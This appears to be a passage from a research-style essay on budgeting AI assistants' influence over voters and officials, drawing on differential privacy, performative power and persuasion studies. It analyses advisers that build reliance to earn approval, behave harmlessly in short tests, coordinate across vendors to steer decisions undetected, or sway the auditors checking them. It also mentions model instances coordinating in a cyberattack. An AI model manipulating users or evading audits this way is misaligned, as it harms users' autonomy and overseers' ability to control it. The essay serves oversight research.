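### A strict limit and a useful assistant

Parliament could skip the per-user limits and set ε = 0.1 for the whole society directly, but the assistant could then hardly help anyone. The limit would require that replacing everything the assistant writes with blank pages have little effect on any outcome.

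Suppose two million households are entitled to housing support but find the forms confusing. If the assistant gave them only blank pages, each household would have an independent 50 per cent chance of claiming, so about a million would claim, with a standard deviation of 707. The society-wide limit lets the assistant make each high total at most 10.5 per cent more likely and each low total at most 9.5 per cent less likely. Within that limit, the assistant can raise the average number of claims by at most about 0.08 standard deviations, or 56 households. Under a per-user limit of 0.1 on each household's own decision, it could have helped 95,000.

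The independence of the households matters because it makes the total very predictable. If a recession or a television campaign could easily move the total by 50,000, the same limit would let the assistant help about 4,000 households, which is still only 0.2 per cent of the households.

Loosening the limit doesn't solve the problem, because ε would have to be about 1.4 million for the assistant to raise each household's chance of claiming from 50 to 75 per cent, and that would rule out almost nothing. Vadhan's remark that a guarantee stops being useful when replacing every record in a database changes little also applies to an assistant. An assistant could still save people time without changing what they decide, but a limit on every outcome would also apply to the time saved.

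### Limiting only named outcomes

One possible solution is to apply the limit only to a short list of outcomes, such as the result of a national election. The assistant could then help every household with forms, as long as its influence on the election stayed within the budget.

Suppose the election is evenly balanced, and events unrelated to the assistant give the government's vote share a standard deviation of two percentage points. Under a limit of ε = 0.1, the assistant can raise the government's chance of winning from 50 to at most 54.8 per cent, as in the evenly split committee. That corresponds to 0.24 points of vote share, or about 72,000 of 30 million voters switching sides.

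A vendor could in principle measure a shift of this size by randomly giving two groups of 680,000 voters different versions of the assistant and asking them afterwards how they voted. However, the vendor would have to try to sway a real election to run this test, and voters in the two groups would talk to each other.

The list itself is a bigger difficulty. An assistant that reminds people to register, or accurately explains what each party would do about rents, uses some of the election's budget. The budget therefore again limits useful advice, this time on the questions where voters most need information. Anyone who wanted to steer the country could also target a decision missing from the list, such as the choice of candidates or the rent bill that follows the election.

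### Counting only a common direction

Parliament could also limit only the influence that pushes people in the same direction. If the assistant moves each of 30 million voters by two points in a random direction, the pushes mostly cancel, and the expected result typically changes by about 110 votes. It changes by 600,000 votes if the assistant moves them all in one direction.

This matches what people usually fear from a single model with a billion users. It would also let an assistant help each person pursue her own aims. But accurate information moves people in a common direction too, as when an honest assistant points out a serious flaw in the rent bill.

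An average can also hide a targeted campaign. Suppose a country has 50 marginal seats and 50 safe ones of equal size. The assistant moves voters two points towards the government in the marginal seats and two points away in the safe ones, so the national average doesn't change. If each marginal seat would otherwise be evenly balanced, with the same two-point uncertainty as before, the government can expect to win 42 of them instead of 25.

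### Performative power

The best-developed measure of influence over a population comes from research on digital platforms. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) · Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over every person u in U

U is the population and F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as releasing a new version of its algorithm. The data point z(u) describes person u as things stand, and z_f(u) describes the same person if the firm took action f. The function dist measures the distance between them, E averages over randomness, and sup takes the largest value over all actions in F. For an AI assistant, z(u) could be the probability that person u votes for the government, and f could be a version of the model with different instructions.

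Performative power takes the worst case over the firm's possible actions but averages the effect over people. The averaging makes it much easier to estimate than ε, because a randomised experiment measures an average effect. The effect of any action the experimenter tries is a lower bound on performative power, and estimating it doesn't require a model of the market or of why people respond. Hardt and colleagues see the measure as a way to flag markets for further investigation, and they distinguish power from harm.

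Performative power measures distances, which don't cancel, so it would count the campaign in the marginal and safe seats as a two-point effect instead of zero. For the same reason, it also counts the effect of an assistant that moves each person towards what they want.

Performative power can set a limit for a named outcome. The average vote can't move further than voters move on average, so in the evenly balanced election above, a performative power of at most 0.24 points would keep the result within ε = 0.1. But such a limit protects small groups poorly. In a country of 65 million, an assistant that dictated every vote of a 650-member parliament would have a performative power of at most 0.00001 over the population's votes.

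### Monopoly, personalisation and competition

Hardt and colleagues study what increases this power in a simple model where a platform accepts or rejects people, who can, with some effort, change their behaviour to get accepted. For example, a video producer might make longer videos to get recommended.

With a single firm, people bear costs no greater than the extra value of acceptance over their best alternative. If this surplus is Δγ, the paper proves that P ≤ 2LΔγ, where L converts people's costs into the distance used to measure power. A firm whose service is no better than the alternatives therefore has no power in this model. The conflict between influence and usefulness is milder here, because the bound allows a useful service to have power but doesn't show that it must.

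A firm reaches its maximum influence by personalising, because a separate rule for each person can push everyone as far as they are willing to go, while a single rule pushes some people hard and leaves others alone.

Competition can remove performative power entirely. The paper proves that when two firms offer perfect substitutes and people always choose the better deal, neither firm has any in a symmetric equilibrium. Both already set the lowest bar for acceptance that doesn't lose them money, and if one raised its bar, people would go to the other.

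This last result probably applies least well to AI advice. In the model, people know how each firm will treat them, but a tenant who asks an assistant about the rent bill can't easily tell whether the answer is slanted, so she has little reason to switch. The theorem also holds one firm's conduct fixed while the other's changes. For a related model in which firms share the market equally, Hardt and colleagues note that colluding firms would regain the power of a monopoly.

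### Measuring a search engine's power

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tested the idea on web search. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the user saw them, and 85 volunteers used it between September 2023 and January 2024. The cleaned data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly 99 per cent of them on Google.

When the extension swapped the first two results on Google, the original top result's share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 per cent. When it swapped the first and third, the original top result lost more than half its clicks. The effect was largest for the 3.2 per cent of events where Google naturally showed a shopping box. There, the top result lost 66 per cent of its clicks when it was moved down one place and appeared below advertisements and boxes, compared with a page that had neither. The researchers recruited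 the volunteers personally, but note that the European Commission reported an effect of similar size for a two-place demotion in the UK.

A firm's power over a market is its effect on the page multiplied by its reach. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a price-comparison site that gets 80 per cent of its search referrals from Google. They assume that 70 per cent of those come when the site ranks in the top two, and reduce the 66 per cent effect by a fifth to be cautious. Multiplying these figures (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66) gives the share of the site's traffic that Google could influence, about 30 per cent. A firm therefore has little power over the whole population if it strongly affects only a few people or reaches many who don't respond.

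### Persuasion by AI

Experiments on political persuasion measure the same kind of effect for AI models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Conversations with the leading models of the time moved agreement by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

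If 5 per cent of a population had such conversations and nobody else changed their minds, a 10-point effect would shift agreement across the whole population by half a point, so performative power would be at least that large.

These results give little support to the theorem about personalisation. Giving the model information about the participant increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and never by more than one point. Two versions of GPT-4o, which differed in their later training but probably not in size, were 3.5 points apart. A routine update by the vendor could therefore affect persuasion more than information about the user does. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it only to persuade, but the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

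Newer models can persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted it by about 13. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on which group the human persuader came from.

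The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost 4.2 points and only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. A cap on speed and length would be far easier to enforce than a limit on ε, but in this experiment it would have removed less than a third of the effect, and it would slow the assistant's useful answers.

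An AI's effect on people's opinions can differ from its effect on their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults talked either to an AI that urged them to sign a real petition or to one that discussed a neutral topic. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. Arguing from information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. A vendor could therefore stay within a limit on changing opinions and still exceed a limit on changing behaviour.

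Outside a study, most people don't sit through a political conversation with a chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) treat reaching people as a separate step from persuading them. In two experiments with 10,417 participants, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements and a longer video. Including the cost of reaching voters, they estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, though traditional methods are much easier to scale up. The experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, so they may understate how persuasive current chatbots are.

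At those prices, 72,000 votes, enough to use up the election budget above, would cost $3.5 million to $5.3 million. The estimate is rough because "persuaded" meant supporting a policy in a survey, not changing a vote. Similarly, a ten-point average shift could mean that everyone moved from 60 to 70 on the scale and nobody voted differently.

None of these experiments recorded how anyone voted or whether a government changed a policy. The AI also argued only one side, as instructed, whereas in a campaign both sides could use it and their effects might partly cancel. On this evidence, an AI set up to persuade can sway many of the people who talk to it, but its effect on a society is still unknown.

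### Rules on manipulation

No law or company policy seems to set a numerical limit on AI influence over a society. The EU's AI Act comes closest, since its ban on manipulative techniques also covers groups, but the ban doesn't depend on how many people change their minds or by how much. The act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight but doesn't limit how many votes a system may influence.

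The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The code's description of this risk covers influence on large populations and on high-stakes decision-makers, which is close to what a society-level budget would limit. However, the code leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

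In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The threshold is based on a model's capabilities, so a model just below it with a billion users could have more total influence than a model above it with a thousand.

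The measurements behind such thresholds can also be weak. Chen, Kalla and colleagues criticise OpenAI's earlier "medium" rating for the persuasiveness of its o1 model because the rating relied mainly on how persuasive raters found a message. Such impressions rarely correlate with how much a message changes minds.

Competition law has already dealt with steering on this scale. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping services in its search results and displaying its own prominently, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission didn't have to set a limit on how much traffic Google could redirect, but it had to show that Google dominated the market, so the same approach might not reach an AI vendor with several strong competitors.

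## How does influence add up over many sessions?

An official who uses the assistant every week may take advice from it for her whole career. The simplest way to total its influence is to add up the ε of each session. If each session can change the probability of each of her possible decisions by a factor of at most e^ε, then by basic composition T sessions can change the probability of any sequence of decisions by a factor of at most e^(Tε). At ε = 0.01 a week, the total over a five-year parliament is 2.6, which allows the probability of a sequence to change by a factor of about 13.

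### Stopping when the budget runs out

The ministry could instead set a budget in advance and switch the assistant off once the official has used up that budget. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) call this kind of rule a privacy filter in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*. Before each query, the filter adds the query's ε to the sum so far and refuses the query if the new sum would exceed the budget. With a budget of 1 and an ε of 0.01 per session, the official gets 100 sessions.

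In practice, she would choose each question after reading the last answer, and some sessions would use more of the budget than others. Earlier composition theorems covered queries chosen this way, but only if people fixed the number of queries and the ε of each beforehand. Rogers and colleagues prove that the ε's still add up when they also depend on earlier answers. For any complete record of answers, the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under two inputs is a sum with one term per query, and no term exceeds that query's ε. The filter keeps the sum of the ε's within the budget for every record it allows, so the logarithm stays within the budget too.

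Without a stopping rule, it may be impossible to state a limit in advance. Rogers and colleagues describe an analyst who keeps requesting noisy counts until one exceeds a threshold. This could take any number of requests, so no finite ε covers the whole process. The same is true of an official who asks for redrafts until she likes one. The ministry could keep a running total of the ε she has used, which the paper calls a privacy odometer, but this would not limit the total.

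The smaller totals from advanced composition are harder to use in a filter because they rely on positive and negative privacy losses cancelling. Someone who can see earlier answers could stop, or use more of the budget, when the positive losses happen to be ahead. Rogers and colleagues show that applying the usual formula to the privacy parameters used so far can give an invalid bound, though they also construct a valid filter with somewhat worse constants. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, find a similar problem with filters that calculate the privacy loss exactly. Such a filter can exceed an (ε, δ) budget, though both parameters grow by a factor that depends only on logarithms of 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. A ministry could avoid these complications by adding up the ε's.

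### Budgets that renew

Officials would probably object to losing the assistant for good after 100 sessions, so the ministry might renew the budget every week. A weekly budget limits how fast influence can build up, but not the total over the years. At ε = 0.1 a week, the total is 5.2 after one year, allowing a factor of about 180, and 52 after ten years, allowing a factor of about 4 × 10^22.

*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) examined how Apple's operating system collected data on emoji, new words and two other features. Each item a computer sent to Apple had an ε of 1 or 2, and the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day. Because Apple renewed this privacy budget every day, the total could reach 480 after 30 days. The paper recommended a sensible limit for the lifetime of the device as well as for each day.

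Renewal is easier to defend for influence than for privacy, because persuasion can fade but a published secret can't be made secret again. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. If opinions kept fading at that rate, about 81 per cent of any shift would remain from one week to the next. An assistant that could move an official by one point a week could then never shift her more than about 5.3 points from where she started. The bound fails if the remaining 40 per cent is permanent, and it doesn't cover decisions she made before the effect faded.

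### A compliance rate that grows with use

A ledger also needs to know what each session costs. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, by Adam Oberman of McGill University, models an adviser whose own messages change that cost. If c_t is the person's compliance rate in round t, her rate in the next round is

c_(t+1) = (1 − d)c_t + η(1 − c_t)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance. It is zero for a plain answer and higher for one that flatters or encourages dependence. It multiplies 1 − c_t, the part of her behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so growth slows as compliance rises. The parameter d is the share of her compliance that fades each round. If every message has the same η, her compliance rate approaches η/(η + d), which is one half when the two are equal. With no fading, it approaches 100 per cent.

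Suppose an official decides one file per session and starts with a compliance rate of 1 per cent. With η = 0.01 and no fading, the model gives these figures:

| Sessions | Compliance rate in the last session | Decisions that follow the advice, on average | The same total if compliance had stayed at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 per cent | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 39 per cent | 11 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 63 per cent | 37 | 1 |
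| 200 | 87 per cent | 114 | 2 |

A ledger that used the starting rate for every session would underestimate the total by a factor of 57 after 200 sessions. The composition rule still holds, because the filter of Rogers and colleagues allows the amount counted for each session to depend on what happened earlier. The filter would stop the official's sessions in time if someone measured her compliance rate before each one. But a swap test needs hundreds or thousands of decisions to measure that rate, and by then it would have changed.

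### When building reliance pays

In the model, the adviser's reward for each message is the person's approval of it. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it lowers approval by s in that round. However, Oberman assumes that a person who defers to the adviser second-guesses it less and rates the same answer more highly. Each unit of compliance therefore adds b to approval in every later round. The discount factor γ (gamma) is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now, so it is close to 1 for an adviser with a long horizon.

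With no fading, one more reliance-building message pays for itself if

bη(1 − c)γ/(1 − γ) > s

The term bη(1 − c) is the extra approval in each later round, and γ/(1 − γ) is the combined weight of all those rounds. The extra approval shrinks as compliance rises, so the best plan is to build reliance at the start and then stop.

The result depends heavily on the horizon. With b = 1 and s = η = 0.1, an optimal adviser never builds reliance at γ = 0.45. At γ = 0.55 it sends two reliance-building messages and stops with compliance at 19 per cent. At γ = 0.9 it sends 21 and stops at 89 per cent, and at γ = 0.99 it sends 44 and stops at 99 per cent. An adviser could therefore appear harmless in a test with short sessions even though the same reward would favour building reliance over a long relationship.

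A bound certified at deployment fails because an official's compliance rate can rise afterwards. Suppose the ministry confirms at launch that her rate is zero, and then checks that no message moves her by more than her current rate. Every message passes, even as the rate rises, because the rate is by definition the furthest a message can move her. Oberman proves that no bound based only on the launch figure can work. For any starting rate below 100 per cent and any claimed ceiling short of total loss, some adviser with a long enough horizon exceeds the ceiling. A launch check therefore can't rule out a large loss, though the theorem doesn't show that every adviser causes one.

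### Caps and resets

Oberman measures loss of control by comparing what a person can guarantee herself, whatever the adviser recommends, with what she could guarantee alone. If the adviser always recommends what she would have chosen anyway, her results don't change. But what she can guarantee still shrinks as she complies more, because she would be less able to resist if the advice turned bad. An influence budget is also based on the worst case.

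A cap on compliance limits this loss if the conversation can't change the cap. When each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person, her total value is at most 1/(1 − γ), and a cap of c̄ limits her loss to c̄/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, a cap of 5 per cent limits the loss to 5 out of a possible 10, while the bound for a cap of 10 per cent or more is at least 10, so it doesn't rule out losing everything. The bound is this loose because following one piece of bad advice can spoil every later round.

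The ministry could impose a cap by lottery. If it gave officials the assistant's memo for one file in ten, drawn at random, at most 10 per cent of decisions could follow a memo, even if the officials relied on the assistant completely. The officials would also have to stop asking the assistant about the other nine files. Below the cap, an adviser that seeks approval would still have a reason to make officials more reliant on it.

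A memory reset can remove that reason. In Oberman's example, compliance returns to zero at the end of each session, with b = 1, s = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95. A reliance-building message in the first round loses 0.1 of approval immediately and adds 0.01 in every later round. In a session of n rounds, the gain is worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(n−1)) = 0.19 × (1 − 0.95^(n−1))

This is 0.097 for fifteen rounds, which is less than the cost, and 0.102 for sixteen, which is more. So the optimal adviser never builds reliance in fifteen-round sessions but does in sixteen-round ones.

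The switch is sudden, but the effect is small at first. In a sixteen-round session, a reliance-building message is worth sending only in the first round, so compliance reaches just 1 per cent. In a thirty-round session, the best plan is to send twelve of these messages, which raises compliance to 11 per cent. With no resets, the best plan is to send 64, which raises compliance to 47 per cent.

The reset removes an incentive but doesn't limit what an adviser can do within a session. An adviser that built reliance for some other reason could still raise compliance to 13 per cent in fifteen rounds at η = 0.01, or to 77 per cent at η = 0.1. The reset also has to change the person, because deleting the assistant's record of past conversations wouldn't remove an official's habit of trusting it. If 5 per cent of her compliance faded with each session she missed, she would have to miss about 50 sessions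 for it to fall from 13 per cent to 1 per cent.

Neither safeguard reverses steering that has already happened. Suppose the ministry owns homes that it can sell but never buy back, and every month the assistant recommends selling them. An official who would otherwise keep them has a compliance rate of 1 per cent, exactly at the cap. The chance that the homes have been sold passes 50 per cent after 69 months and reaches 91 per cent after 20 years, and resetting her compliance to zero after a sale would not recover them.

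How bad the loss looks depends on when it is valued. Valued at launch, with a monthly discount factor of γ = 0.95, the expected loss is only 16 per cent of the homes' total value, because most of it comes late and is heavily discounted. That is within the cap's guarantee of 20 per cent, but it would probably not reassure the tenants in year 20.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman calls the equation for compliance a caricature. It gives each person one compliance rate, but a real official might accept all of the assistant's grammar corrections and ignore its views on rents. She could then stay under a 10 per cent cap on her average compliance while relying completely on the assistant for one kind of file. Reliance in the model also grows even if the advice is bad, whereas a real official might stop trusting an assistant whose advice had embarrassed her.

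The model also holds the person's preferences fixed. If years of use persuaded an official that landlords' income matters more than tenants' security, she might decide differently even if she followed the assistant no more often than before. Oberman leaves this kind of influence to future work. The model also holds her unaided ability fixed. An official who hasn't drafted a clause for five years may no longer be able to, and resetting her compliance wouldn't restore the skill.

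The guarantee covers one person's relationship with one adviser, so it doesn't limit the effect on an institution. Even with a cap of 1 per cent on each official, the assistant could almost always block the rent bill if one objection were enough to send it back. The ministry would therefore also need a limit on the assistant's influence over its joint decision.

Oberman also warns that the people who enforce an institution's cap use AI themselves. Suppose an auditor working alone would notice 90 per cent of breaches, but she drafts her reports with the same assistant and accepts its verdict 30 per cent of the time. If the assistant always reports that there is no breach, she notices only 63 per cent. The assistant's advice then affects how strictly the ministry applies the cap. The ministry could make its auditors work without the assistant, but they would still read files that other officials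 had written with it. Whoever decides next year's cap may also use the assistant.

### Evidence from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the largest study of these effects in ordinary use. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers used AI models to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. When checked, over 95 per cent of the AI ratings were within one level of the human ratings on a four-level scale.

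The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following advice never tell the assistant.

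Even small rates could add up for a frequent user. If every conversation carried an independent 0.018 per cent chance of such an action, someone who had 1,000 conversations in a year would have a 16 per cent chance of at least one. But the risk was higher in conversations where users showed signs of dependence or distress, so the chance is probably much lower for most people and much higher for a few.

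To measure the trend over time, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell again towards the end of the period.

The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but unfolded over several months. More users were discussing personal topics, but that can't fully explain it, because the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to disclose their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Complaints about simple failures may also have become rarer as models improved, which would make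 other conversations a larger share of the sample.

The ratings give some support to Oberman's assumption that reliance earns approval. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risks, though they may have liked being agreed with. Users who had acted against their own values gave ratings well below average, often because they already regretted what they had done.

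It's less clear that training rewards this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering replies much.

The study rated each conversation separately, so the rise doesn't show that any one user's compliance grew. To test Oberman's equation, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and measure how often they took the advice.

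## When should several AI instances or vendors count as one source?

Suppose the ministry gives every source of AI advice its own limit of ε = 0.1 on the rent bill. If each of the 400 officials uses a separate instance of one vendor's model, and each instance counts as a source, the limits add up to 40, which rules out almost nothing. If the vendor counts as one source, the total is 0.1. The same problem arises between vendors, because two companies may sell assistants built on the same model. A single limit on all AI messages would avoid this problem, but each vendor sees only its own assistant's messages.

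Instances matter because their messages can change together, like the correlated votes in the committee. If each instance independently has a 1 per cent chance of misreading a clause in the bill, four of the 400 officials get the wrong reading on average. But if the instances share the error, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 400 officials get the wrong reading.

### Why messages change together

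Instances of one model share weights, the numbers that training produced. An update can change every instance on the same day, and between updates they all have the same blind spots. Random sampling makes their wording differ but may not remove a shared error.

Models with different weights can still have learned from the same data. If a website misreports how fast rents are rising, two vendors' models may both repeat the figure. The ministry can also give both assistants a shared source itself, by supplying them with the same briefing note.

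Instances can also communicate, so an error or a plan in one can spread to the others. In July 2026, instances of one developer's model coordinated with each other during a cyberattack.

Two models can agree by chance. If both answer a question wrongly and each picks at random from three wrong options, they will pick the same one a third of the time. Such a match gives no reason to expect their next errors to match. The case for a shared limit depends on whether a single cause, such as an update or a false web page, could change both models' messages.

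### Two advisers who are harmless separately

Adding up separate limits can badly underestimate the total when sources are linked. Let s be a secret bit, and let r be the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. One message contains r. The other contains s ⊕ r, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Each message is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever s is, so each satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0. But anyone who has both messages can work out s, so the true ε for the pair is infinite even though the separate limits add up to 0.

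The composition rule doesn't apply here because it assumes that each output has its own randomness, and both messages use the same coin. Alabi and Nuradha (2026), in *When Does Quantum Differential Privacy Compose?*, prove a similar result for quantum systems, in which two perfectly private outputs jointly reveal a bit. They attribute the failure to quantum measurement, but the coin example shows that ordinary shared randomness is enough to cause it. Suitable separate measurements of their two outputs produce exactly this pair of messages. They also prove that privacy losses add up when separate processes act on separate inputs, under some conditions on the observer.

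Suppose a minister asks two vendors' assistants whether rents will rise and signs a bill only if they agree. Someone who controls both assistants tosses a coin to choose the first one's answer, then makes the second agree if he wants the bill signed and disagree if he doesn't. Each assistant predicts a rise half the time, so checking one vendor's answers would reveal no slant, yet together the answers determine whether the minister signs. The assistants don't need to communicate, because both could replace the coin toss with whether the file number's last digit is odd or even.

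If the ministry ran a swap test before anyone coordinated the assistants, it would also find nothing, because the test averages over the second assistant's answers. As long as the second assistant predicts a rise half the time, independently of the first, the bill passes half the time whatever the first answers. The strict definition of an influence budget does catch the problem, because it holds the second answer fixed. If that answer is "rise", the first assistant's answer alone determines whether the bill passes, so its ε is infinite.

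The ministry could instead randomise both vendors' memos at once and compare all four combinations. Suppose the effect of one vendor's memo differs by five percentage points depending on which memo the other vendor supplies. Detecting that difference takes about 12,600 decisions, or two and a half years of hardship grants. This is four times as many decisions as it takes to detect a five-point effect of one memo. With ten vendors and two memos from each, there would be 1,024 combinations.

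### When limits can be added again

Research on correlated data shows when privacy losses can be added together. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) studies Pufferfish privacy, a definition for cases where one person's record reveals something about other people. For example, if a patient's record is deleted from a database on an infectious disease, the records of relatives she infected can still reveal something about her. Pufferfish privacy limits how much an output can change an observer's odds on a secret, given assumptions about how the data are distributed.

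However, the guarantee can fail when an algorithm runs more than once. In a small version of one of their examples, a database records three fair coin tosses. Half the time, the algorithm publishes whether the second and third tosses each match the first. Otherwise it publishes whether the number of heads is odd. Neither output reveals anything about any single toss, but the two together reveal all three, and getting both takes three runs on average.

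Bai and colleagues prove that algorithms' Pufferfish limits add up only if the algorithms satisfy extra inequalities. If the inequalities must also still hold after further processing of the output, each one has to look like a differential privacy bound between two particular datasets. This supports the strict version of an influence budget rather than one that averages over what other advisers usually write.

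When a secret has only a statistical link to the data, such as a driver's risk profile that an insurer infers from a car's records, adding up each algorithm's privacy loss generally doesn't give a valid limit on the total, even if the algorithms are independent. *Differential Confounding Privacy and Inverse Composition* (Zhang, Malin and colleagues, 2024) splits the total loss into a term for each algorithm, a term for the link between the secret and the data, and terms for groups of algorithms that depend on each other. The simple sum includes only the first kind of term.

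The coin example shows how this could happen in a ministry. Suppose a vendor has a hidden aim, s, and sends a memo containing r to one department and a memo containing s ⊕ r to another. Each department follows its own memo. The departments share no randomness, and neither decision alone depends on the vendor's aim, but whether the two decisions match depends on it completely. A limit on how each decision responds to the vendor's aim would not capture this, because it would be zero for both departments. A limit on how each decision responds to its memo would be infinite, which at least reveals the danger. *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025) proves an addition rule for its own definition of privacy, but only for independent algorithms.

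The ministry could treat all linked sources as one group, which is safe but can leave very little budget for each. Bai and colleagues provide a less drastic calculation. If an algorithm has a limit of ε for each entry in a database, its Pufferfish limit for a secret is at most

bε + a(b)

Here b is the number of entries most closely tied to the secret. The secret may still affect the remaining entries, and a(b) is the logarithm of the largest factor by which it can change their probabilities. The formula holds for any b, so the curator can choose the value that gives the smallest total.

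Suppose the ministry uses 20 assistants, each with a limit of 0.05. If they count as one group, their limits add up to 1. Now suppose a fault in one assistant is closely tied to three others, and can change the probabilities of the remaining 16 assistants' messages by a factor of at most 1.22, whose logarithm is 0.2. The limit for that fault is then 4 × 0.05 + 0.2, or 0.4. The ministry couldn't calculate a(b) from the average similarity of the assistants, because a(b) covers the worst case. If someone could rewrite the messages of all 20 at will, the total would be 1 again.

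### How similar are different vendors' models?

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers check whether they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Helm, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

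After adjustment for accuracy and other known features, models from the same company had an agreement rate only about 2 percentage points higher on Helm, and 7 on Hugging Face, than models from different companies. Most of the similarity is therefore also present between models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. The models in this study are now old, but if that pattern has continued, current models may be even more alike.

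Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers seem plausible enough to mislead any model and some official answers are mistaken. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's tendency to favour certain answer positions. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and GPT-4.1 and the Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. With so few questions, there is only weak evidence that they match more often than the baseline predicts.

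*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) presents a measure that may be more useful for deciding which vendors to group. Suppose two models both get 10 questions wrong and give the same answer to 6 of them, and each model gets another 10 wrong alone. Kim and colleagues would report 60 per cent agreement. The newer measure divides the 6 matching answers by all 30 questions that at least one model got wrong, which gives 20 per cent, so it also reflects how often the models fail together. Its baseline uses how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question, which helps to distinguish a link specific to the two models from a mistake that most models make.

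For open-ended answers, Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which different models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

Forecasts give less clear evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This is weak evidence for Spiro's conclusion that the three models act as one source with some noise, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happen, even two forecasters who pick their probabilities at random between 0 and 1 have an error correlation of 0.75. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a more convincing sign of a shared slant.

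Spiro also looked for this slant in human forecasts after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear effect, but the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

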